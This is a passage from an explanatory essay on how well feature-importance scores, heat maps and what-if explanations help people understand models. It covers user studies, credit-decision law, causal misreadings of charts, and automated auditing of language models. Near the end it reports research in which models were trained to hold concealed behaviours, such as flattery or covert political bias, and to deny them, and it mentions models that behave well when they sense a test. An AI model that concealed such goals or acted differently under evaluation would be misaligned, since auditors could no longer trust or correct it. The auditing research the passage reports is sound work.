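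That last effect suggests that some participants rated how important the word would have been to them rather than to the model. Their comments also suggest this. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, despite noting that the AI had coloured it red. Another wrote of a faintly coloured surname that the model "probably didn't even notice" it. People who expect a model to reason as they do will tend to play down surprising scores, even though these can be the most useful ones to an auditor. For example, some people might have discounted a heat map that highlighted the parameter names behind Gemma's mistake.

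Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. The effects of word length, sentence length and sentence order appeared again, and this time a word's position in its sentence and its capitalization also mattered. A third study, with 60 people, used real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length was the only unwanted influence to appear in all three studies. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later reproduced the effects of word length, sentence order and capitalization with SHAP scores on sentences from Wikipedia. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the influence of word length, so designers can fix at least that part of the problem.

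### Whether scores help people choose or predict a model

People may misread the importance of individual words and still learn something useful about the model. Most of the larger tests of this were from 2020 to 2023, and the better ones included a sham explanation as a placebo.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave 796 online workers ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants saw bar charts of each model's most important features and had to choose the more accurate model. Both would be tested on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Some participants saw SHAP scores, others saw the weights of simple linear models (ridge and lasso regression), and a placebo group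 saw random scores.

| Scores shown | Correct, shorter list of features | Correct, longer list of features |
|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The placebo group's 60.2 percent looks odd, since random bars contain no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the lower displayed error, although they were told not to rely on it. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten cases with the shorter list and six of the ten with the longer one, which almost exactly matches the placebo results. Without this group, SHAP's 69.5 percent would have looked like a gain of about 20 points over guessing, but its advantage over random bars was about 9 points, and only about 3 with the shorter list. Results also varied widely between cases, and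 with so few cases the 9-point advantage may not carry over to other listings.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heat maps help people predict an image model's answers. Its three main experiments analysed data from 723 of the 1,150 people who took part. Participants studied images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new images. While studying, some saw heat maps, some saw only the images, and a control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching areas and had nothing to do with the model. Nobody saw a map during the test, because a map of a new image might give away the answer.

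One model distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart. The third labelled photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, and it had mislabelled half of the images participants saw. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over three rounds for three of the six methods tested.

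| Maps shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |

Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on wolves and huskies is among the best evidence that people can learn from heat maps what drives a model. In that case, the driver was a visible region, which the map highlighted. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which region a model uses but not what it uses in that region. Knowing that a model uses the ears does not help if both kinds of fox have ears and the difference lies in their shape. Consistent with this, the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

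A common automated test of faithfulness removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's confidence drops. Results on this test did not predict which maps would help people. Methods that did well on it were often among the least useful, so a developer who relies on it alone could choose a method whose maps people learn less from.

Experience with machine learning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and excluded one. In one task, participants saw an image and a model's verdict on whether it contained a train or bus, then predicted whether blurring part of the image would change the verdict. Blurring is a counterfactual edit, so the task comes close to testing whether heat maps help people identify which inputs drove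 the output. People without maps were right 56.9 percent of the time. People with maps from two real methods averaged between 58.3 and 65.3 percent, but no difference was statistically significant. With only six people in each group, the study could have missed an improvement of 10 points or more.

Im and colleagues also used simple rules to make artificial maps that gave strong clues to the answers. In a second task, participants mainly had to predict which of two models would judge an image correctly, and the difference between the models' artificial maps always revealed the answer. People who saw these maps throughout were right 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for people who saw no maps, but this difference wasn't significant either. Participants interpreted the artificial maps in widely varying ways, so people may miss the answer even when a map contains it.

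The maps may also have distracted people from a simpler pattern. In the blurring task, when the model predicted "no train or bus", blurring part of the image did not change its prediction. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this when they described the model, but only three of the 24 who had seen maps from real methods did. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, though the researchers noticed it only when they read the answers afterwards. Some participants with maps instead offered elaborate theories, such as that the model looked for streaks of similar colour. An earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), also found that heat maps taught people some of the features a network responds to but gave very limited help in predicting its answers to new images.

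The most informative recent study, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), examined how people reason from importance scores. It had 335 online participants predict the answers of models that classified wines, incomes and forests from five data fields. One group saw signed bars, which point towards one answer or the other. Another saw bars that showed only the size of each field's importance, and a third saw no scores. The 335 exclude another 165 people who failed a simple check of whether they understood the display.

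In an earlier session, 20 students thought aloud while doing the same task. Everyone who saw signed bars added them up and chose the side with the larger total. Unsigned bars caused more confusion. Some students ignored the values of the fields and looked for patterns in the bars, using rules such as that a wine must be type 1 if its vinegar taint was more important than its alcohol. Others gave up on the bars. In the larger group, the answers in 22 to 35 percent of sessions with unsigned bars fitted a strategy of ignoring the scores.

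Participants who could see signed bars during the test predicted the models' outputs better than people with no scores. But signed scores add up to the model's output, so a person can read off the answer without learning how the model treats any field. The rounds in which Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid the scores provide better evidence. In those rounds, people who had trained with either kind of bar generally still did better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the models, at least with five fields. The group without scores was small, roughly one participant in seven, and the results varied between the three datasets.

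Other recent studies provide weaker evidence about understanding. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw only the parts of a photograph that a method had marked as important, and guessed what the object was. They preferred the paper's own method in 60.1 percent of trials, but guessed correctly slightly more often with Grad-CAM (91.7 percent against 89.7). A map that outlined the object would score well on this test even if the model had relied on the background. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether each map gave them enough information to understand the model's decision, which measures only how plausible they found the maps.

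### A flaw that nobody suspects

An auditor often wants to find an influential input that nobody has suspected. For example, a model that reads X-rays may have learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, because most of the images with that tag came from patients with the same diagnosis. Researchers call such a feature a spurious signal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious signal to someone who didn't already suspect it.

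Researchers trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, after adding a tag to every image of a child before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they made a counterfactual edit, adding the tag to images that the model had placed in other age groups and counting how often it moved them to the pre-puberty group. They classified a model as flawed if it moved more than 85 percent of these images, and as sound if it moved less than 10 percent.

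Heat maps of the flawed models highlighted the tag when the image contained one, but otherwise gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. An auditor who looked only at ordinary images would therefore miss the flaw. The maps did worse when the signal was a blurred background, which they failed to reveal reliably even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The maps also often highlighted the tag for sound models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that a model used it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. In an experiment with photographs of dogs, maps from the four methods they tested scored 0.71 to 0.88 for flawed models and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones.

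In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. In the group without a warning, people who saw no explanations gave both the sound and the flawed model a median rating of 4, while people who saw heat maps gave the sound model 4 and the flawed one 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, since a 3 is not a rejection. Their conclusion is fair if the aim is to stop a bad model, but the lower median suggests that the maps made some people more cautious. Among people who saw heat maps, the median for the flawed model was still 3 with a warning. It fell to 2 only among people who were warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which scores concepts that a person has named in advance.

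*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, proposing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. Even given the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, a heat map could give an auditor an idea to test if she looks at enough varied images. Once she suspects the tag, though, she no longer needs the map, because she can add the tag to other X-rays and count the changed answers, as the researchers did. Explanation methods can also be deliberately manipulated, as Dinu and colleagues point out, so an auditor should be wary of scores she did not compute herself.

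### Reasons that the law requires

Some laws entitle people to reasons for a decision, and lenders can use importance scores to produce them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Its official commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a scoring system made the decision. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those whose total score was at or just above the passing score, then pick the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

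These are the two baselines in the points example. If the lender gave only one reason, it would be her income by the first method and her time in the job by the second. According to the commentary, the lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of employment" on the notice without saying how long would have been enough.

EU law is less specific about form. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied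 to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It added that it might be sufficient to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. A list of importance scores does not provide this information, because it does not describe the effect of a counterfactual edit.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a further right to people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A chart of importance scores could supply only part of this explanation, because it describes the system's output and leaves out what the organisation's staff did with it.

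Experts disagree about how well such charts serve these purposes. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations the GDPR calls for, one expert said that SHAP charts made the model understandable, while two others thought they might mislead. Another said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". A list of reasons can help an applicant contest a decision by showing which records to check for errors.

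An importance score does not show a refused applicant what would have changed the decision. If the applicant in the points example learned that her main problem was her time in the job, she might wait three years to reach the average of eight years. With the same income, she would then have 72 points, and the lender would refuse her again.

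## Charts and what-if explanations that change beliefs about the world

A person can be right about what drove a system's output and still draw a false conclusion about the world. Suppose a company trains a model to predict who earns a high salary, and the model's only input is whether each employee keeps a plant in the office. At this company, 70 percent of people with private offices earn high salaries, compared with 30 percent of people in the open-plan area. Plants don't affect pay, but people with private offices have more room for them.

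| | In private offices | In the open-plan area | Share with high salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 plant owners | 80 | 20 | 62% |
| 100 other employees | 20 | 80 | 38% |

The model learns to give plant owners a 62 percent chance of a high salary and everyone else 38 percent. If an auditor makes a counterfactual edit to the model's input, changing "no plant" to "plant" in someone's record, the predicted chance rises by 24 points, so the plant field is a driver of the output. But an employee who actually buys a plant will earn the same salary as before.

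The outcome a model predicts can also cause one of its inputs. For example, a model might learn that people who rent penthouses earn more, because high earners can afford the rent. A model may also not use a cause of high pay if its other inputs already carry the same information, so a field's absence from the explanation doesn't show that it has no effect on pay.

Whether the confusion does any harm depends on what the person wants. Someone who was refused a loan wants the lender to change its decision, so she needs to know what the lender's model responds to. But someone who wants a higher salary gains nothing by changing a model's prediction of it.

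### Advice based on a predicted salary

A counterfactual, or what-if, explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether such explanations affect what people believe about the world. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another was told that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a what-if explanation for each of nine factors. One explanation was that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The other factors included an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse. The researchers made up the system and its explanations.

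Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor to raise his salary. The explanations raised the recommendations significantly above those of both other groups (p < 0.001). Compared with the prediction alone, they did not detectably change how well people thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36). So the explanations made people readier to tell Tom to buy a plant, beyond any effect on whether they expected plant owners to earn more.

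The recommendations for a degree and for a change of sector did not differ significantly between the groups, probably because people already thought these were good ways to earn more.

The overall effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report that the group a person was in accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in the ratings. They plot the ratings but don't state the averages.

A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and tested a correction. Half the participants read a note stating that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. Those who received explanations also read that the explanations described these correlations. Those who heard nothing about AI read a general version of the note. The note lowered recommendations among people who received explanations (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who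 saw only the prediction. It had no detectable effect on anyone else.

The note did not return recommendations to what they would have been without the AI. In the pairwise tests in Tešić and Hahn's preprint, people who saw both the explanations and the note still gave higher recommendations than people who saw a note but heard nothing about AI (p = 0.002). The prediction alone was enough to raise recommendations in this experiment.

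The p-values may also be too small, because the test seems to have treated all 837 ratings, nine from each of 93 people, as independent. Counting each rating as a separate observation in the usual formula gives the reported 3 percent: (27 − 2) / (837 − 3) = 0.03, where 27 is the test statistic. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so such a test overstates the evidence. The explanations' effect is still fairly believable, since it was strong in the first experiment and appeared again in the second. The case for the note rests on one comparison at p = 0.01, which might not be significant under a stricter test.

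What-if explanations may also help people less than designers expect. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared importance scores, two kinds of what-if explanation, and no explanation. It did not confirm earlier findings that ordinary what-if explanations, which name a single changed value, improve understanding and trust.

### A scatterplot beside a causal claim

Some data tools generate causal claims themselves. When a user of Tableau, a program for making charts, asked why Massachusetts had the highest average ACT mathematics score, its Explain Data feature pointed to the state's low teenage pregnancy rate. It also displayed a scatterplot, with one dot per state, in which states with lower pregnancy rates had higher scores.

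*Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (Law, Lo and colleagues, 2021) tested how such displays affect belief. The researchers collected data on US states, found pairs of variables that were strongly correlated (above 0.7 or below −0.7), and wrote 90 causal claims about them. A hundred people then judged whether the claims were reasonable. All 20 people who saw the claim that low employment leads to high poverty called it reasonable. Most rejected the claim that fewer deaths in car crashes lead to higher mathematics scores. Other claims were hard to judge, such as the claim that smoking leads to poor eyesight.

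In the first of two experiments, 200 people each read nine answers to "why" questions about states, three of each kind. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The first showed only the claim. The second added a scatterplot, the third also included a sentence describing the correlation, and the fourth also warned that the chart showed only correlation and that correlation is not causation. Participants rated their agreement with each claim, and later their trust in the system, from −3 to +3.

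They then saw a scatterplot of child mortality against an unnamed "Variable X" and rated whether it implied that a high value of X contributed to a state's high child mortality. Hiding the name kept them from relying on common sense.

| Display | Reasonable claims | Hard-to-judge claims | Unreasonable claims | Trust in system | Plot implies X is a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.95 | 0.04 | −1.44 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
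| Scatterplot added | 2.04 | 0.87 | −0.47 | 0.76 | 1.88 |
| Description also added | 2.13 | 1.20 | −0.26 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Warning also added | 1.65 | 0.62 | −0.55 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

Adding the scatterplot raised agreement with unreasonable claims by 0.97 points and with hard-to-judge claims by 0.83. These are moderate effects, about 0.5 and 0.7 of the reported standard deviations. The plot had no significant effect on agreement with reasonable claims, which most people already accepted. Trust seemed to rise with the extra material, but not significantly (p = 0.06).

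It may have been reasonable for people to be influenced by the plot, because it showed a real correlation, which is some evidence of a causal link. On average, they still disagreed with the unreasonable claims. But all four groups tended to agree that the plot implied a causal link for Variable X, which is harder to defend because a correlation with an unnamed variable is very weak evidence of causation. When asked to explain their answers, 46 percent of participants cited the correlation, and only 8.5 percent objected that correlation is not causation.

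The warning lowered agreement with reasonable claims by 0.48 points, about half a standard deviation, compared with the same display without it. It also lowered agreement that the plot implied a cause by 0.58 points, though people who read the warning still agreed with this on average.

### The second experiment

Law and colleagues then gave another 200 people the same four displays with nine claims that were all reasonable. This time the displays made no significant difference to agreement, trust or the answers about Variable X.

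The scatterplot's effect could not recur because it had appeared only for claims that people doubted, and the new set contained none. The plot had also made no significant difference for reasonable claims in the first experiment, so the two results agree.

The warning's effects could have recurred but did not. Law and colleagues suggest that people ignored the warning because they trusted the system more than people did in the first experiment. Average trust was 1.70, compared with 0.71, and 35 people said they had noticed flaws in the system's reasoning, compared with 97. If this explanation is right, warnings work worst in systems whose answers all sound sensible, where false answers are also hardest to notice.

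The warning's first result may also have been partly luck. One of the two significant comparisons for reasonable claims had a p-value of 0.044, and Law and colleagues described that experiment's data quality as poor after replacing 123 people who failed the checks or typed nonsense. Or the warning may have had a real effect in the second experiment that was smaller and could easily go undetected with groups of 50. An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to a reliable or an unreliable system, with or without the warning.

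### The form of the chart

Law and colleagues compared a scatterplot with no chart. Among displays of the same data, scatterplots seem to be one of the safer choices. Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, generated 100 points with a correlation of 0.6 and relabelled them to fit four topics, such as how often students eat breakfast and their grades. Each of 136 people saw a bar graph, a line graph, a scatterplot and a written summary, each on a different topic. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a causal statement, such as that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

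Agreement averaged 76.6 for bar graphs, 71.3 for text, 68.4 for line graphs and 67.3 for scatterplots. When people wrote their own conclusions, 39 percent of those based on text and 34 percent of those based on bar graphs were causal, compared with about 20 percent for line graphs and scatterplots. Agreement that the variables were correlated was nearly the same for all four displays, so the bar graphs did not simply make the relationship look stronger.

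The bar graph and the text had both divided students into two groups, those who ate breakfast often and those who didn't. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested grouping separately with 129 people and variables without meaningful names. Causal ratings averaged 84.8 when the chart showed two groups, 83.0 with eight and 63.7 with sixteen. When the number of groups was balanced across chart types, participants gave bars slightly lower causal ratings than dots or lines. So the high ratings for bar graphs in the earlier test probably came from the grouping. Some participants had also mentioned experiments when they saw two bars, perhaps because reports of experiments often use such charts to compare treated and untreated groups.

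But as the number of groups rose from two to sixteen, ratings of correlation fell from 92.3 to 69.8, about as much as causal ratings did. Averaging many points into two hides how much individuals differ, which makes the relationship look tidier. Much of the effect of grouping may therefore come from people overestimating the correlation, then treating it as causal as readily as they usually would.

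### What people believed before they saw the chart

The topic of a chart mattered much more to Xiong and colleagues' participants than its form. Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the influence of topic directly in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*. They first asked 92 people to rate 56 possible causal links from 1 to 5 without showing them a chart. Of these, 86 gave a 1 to the idea that ice cream sales cause shark attacks, and 85 gave a 4 or 5 to the link between alcohol and liver disorders.

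Another 229 people then rated the same links while looking at charts of invented data, in which the association ranged from none to very strong. Going from no association to the strongest raised the causal rating by 1.26 points for links that had seemed unlikely and by 1.01 points for links that had seemed likely. Prior belief had an effect of similar size. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that likely links were rated about 0.9 points higher than unlikely ones when line charts showed no association.

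These prior beliefs were averages from the earlier group, so the study doesn't show how any one person combined her own belief with a chart. But the pattern fits the advice to Tom. Few people will buy a plant to earn more, even if an explanation makes them slightly more willing to recommend it. An explanation is more dangerous when it cites a factor that sounds like a cause but isn't one. If a model relied on hours of sleep only because well-paid people can afford quieter homes, its explanation would match what most readers already believe, and they would have little reason to question it.

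### What a warning costs

A good remedy would reduce belief in false causal claims more than in true ones. Law and colleagues' warning did not clearly do this. Agreement fell by 0.48 points for reasonable claims, 0.58 for hard-to-judge ones and 0.29 for unreasonable ones. Only the fall for reasonable claims was statistically significant, but the fall for hard-to-judge claims was about as large relative to the spread of the ratings. The warning therefore seems to have made people more cautious in general.

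The warning also failed to undo the effect of the scatterplot. People who saw the full display with its warning still rated unreasonable claims 0.89 points higher than people who saw the claims alone. The average gap between ratings of reasonable and unreasonable claims was 3.39 points for the claims alone and 2.20 for the full display, so the extra material left people less able to tell the two apart.

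Law and colleagues argue that people should doubt even a plausible claim if they can't check it. By that standard, lower agreement is an improvement. But the same warning would be just as accurate beside a chart of smoking and lung cancer. A reader who took it as a reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer would be worse off, because other evidence has established that it does.

Some people also learn the slogan "correlation is not causation" without understanding it. Xiong and colleagues found participants who seemed to use it as a reason to deny that a chart showed any correlation, although it plainly did.

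Tešić and Hahn's note looks better targeted, since it lowered recommendations only where explanations had raised them. It was also more specific, telling people what the AI had learned and what its explanations described. But recommendations were lower with the note for almost all of the nine factors, and the paper reports no separate test for the degree. The note may have made people less willing to give Tom good advice as well as bad.

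Designers could instead reword the explanation. "If Tom had owned an office plant" invites the reader to imagine a different Tom, whereas "If Tom's record had listed an office plant" describes only a change to his record, not what would happen if he bought a plant. An experiment like Tešić and Hahn's could test whether this wording helps without making people doubt the advice to get a degree.

### Comparing similar cases

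A chart can also supply the comparison that a causal claim needs. *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (Kaul, Borland and colleagues, 2021) presents CoFact, a tool that does this. If a user selects people who are active on social media, for example, an ordinary chart compares their happiness with everyone else's. CoFact divides everyone else in two and puts the half most similar to the selected group on the other recorded features into a matched subset. If the selected group and the matched subset are equally unhappy, social media probably doesn't explain the unhappiness.

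In a study with 30 participants, people who saw the matched subsets became less confident about weak relationships and remained more confident about strong ones. A general warning lacks this selective effect. Borland, Wang and Gotz (2024) add in *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* that people with the matched subsets were significantly better at identifying correlations that other variables explained. They also acknowledge that the extra charts are harder to read and slow people down.

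A display with more charts might help just because people study it for longer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024) therefore included a control display with a single chart and another with two charts, one for the selected group and one for everyone else. Wang and colleagues report that later work with static charts also found that matched subsets help people reason about causes. Much of this evidence comes from the group that built CoFact, so independent tests would be useful.

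The benefit depends on how well the groups match. Suppose the company with the office plants also records who has a private office. CoFact's rule would pick 50 of the 100 employees without plants: all 20 with private offices and 30 from the open-plan area. Of these 50, 46 percent earn high salaries, compared with 62 percent of plant owners. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 16, but a user could still conclude that plants help. A smaller subset of 20 people with private offices and 5 without would have the same mix as the plant owners, and the gap would disappear. If the company didn't record who has a private office, CoFact couldn't match on it.

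Matching on the wrong feature can hide a real effect. In one illustration, Kaul and colleagues match people on overall well-being, among other things, before comparing their happiness. Two groups with equal well-being will probably be about equally happy, whatever effect social media has on them.

Matching also doesn't show which of two things caused the other. If the company compared penthouse renters with otherwise similar employees, the renters would still earn more, because their higher pay lets them afford the rent. The company would need to know whether their salaries rose before or after they moved in.

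## What auditors gain from running experiments

Some auditors can only read the transcript, meaning the text that went into the model and the text that came out. Others can also read the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes the text. Still others can edit the input and run the model again. With a simple chatbot, anyone who can send prompts can do this, but reading activations requires a copy of the model or the company's help.

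In the most direct comparison, Karvonen and colleagues ran thousands of counterfactual edits, then tested how well language models could predict the results from the transcript alone or from the transcript and the activations.

### An automated investigator

Their pipeline, called CHIVE, is the one that traced Gemma's mistake to its parameter names. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times at temperature 1.0. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
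2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses to each prompt and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the model's behaviour is. It passes on behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30 percent of responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour, and this question then stays fixed.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and compares the rates. It usually tries 5 to 15 edits, with 10 to 15 in the more thorough version. A separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
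4. A judge model reads the whole record and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. It checks, among other things, that each edit changed only what its description mentions. In the thorough version, the researchers average five such scores and discard any investigation below 8.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Opus fees. The thorough version costs about $1.90: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for judging. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study, which must write 300 to 450 responses for the edits alone.

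In one case, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a short story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The investigator then moved the show within the list. The model chose it in all 30 responses when it came first, but in only 4 of 30 (13 percent) when it came last, which is about the rate expected from picking two shows at random. The show's position therefore drove the choice, whereas anyone who believed the reasoning would have expected the model to choose the show from anywhere in the list.

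The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. As in the Gemma case, a claim counted as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They dropped the claims in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

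The high threshold for labelling a claim "true" is especially useful when an investigator tests many edits. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time, and an investigator tries 15 edits that have no effect, with 30 runs of each. The chance that at least one edit will seem to move the rate by 30 points or more is roughly one in four, while the chance for 50 points is well under 1 percent. The label "false" is less certain, since an edit that lowers the true rate from 50 to 25 percent would appear to move it by less than 15 points about one time in five.

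Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured rates. They don't treat the investigator's written explanations as the truth, because many probably get something wrong or miss an important driver. Moving *Phineas and Ferb* to the end of the list shows that its position mattered. The broader claim that the model prefers whatever comes first would need tests with other shows and lists.

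### What reading the activations added

To test what activations add, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen word.
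- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations at a chosen word into features, each with a short label.

Opus could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

Opus correctly judged about 73 percent of the true claims and 74 percent of the false ones with the transcript alone. None of the tools improved on this. The table gives scores for Opus and two other predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

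| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools made little difference to Opus and GPT-5.5, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers looked for a benefit by varying the number of calls, repeating the test on Qwen3-8B, and using another model to refine each tool's instructions overnight, but they found none.

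Opus's verdicts did depend on the tools. When given the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

One reason the tools didn't help is that their output rarely linked a cause to an effect. The researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims whose edit had changed the behaviour, and found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of them (0.6 percent). Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. But adding these clues to a prediction based on the transcript raised its score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

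The autoencoder's descriptions could mislead Opus, but in one case they helped it correct a prediction. Gemma had explained an odd expression in some code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, had produced it. Opus first predicted that Gemma would explain the expression differently without the surrounding code. But the descriptions kept mentioning compiler optimisation and never decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorised a link between the expression and compiler optimisation. Opus then predicted that the explanation would stay the same, and it did.

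In the other case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped Gemma from using it. From the transcript alone, Opus put the chance that changing the default would have this effect at 56 percent. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had picked the name because it was well known, and lowered its estimate to 32 percent.

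Supporters of these tools argue that auditors should use them to suggest hypotheses, which experiments can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, and whoever writes the description knows the answer and may hint at it. Still, if a capable model can usually guess the cause from the behaviour, an auditor who can run experiments has less need for a tool to suggest it.

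The test covered only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and tools that only read activations. An auditor may also want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. No single edit to the prompt cleanly isolates that cause, so auditors sometimes have to rely on activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that their result is a bad sign for such cases, because auditors have no other way to check the tools in them.

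### Auditing games

Tools of this kind have done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to discover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective, but that count doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses at the behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

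The benefit of tools that use activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Some models had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it and had received the milder form of training against confession. On these, the success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent on average with the five activation tools. Among models that had instead learned from example conversations, it was about 34 percent either way. Where the training against confession was stronger, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with the tools than without them. (The five include two that alter the activations, one of which did harm overall.)

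The tools helped a great deal with some behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy.

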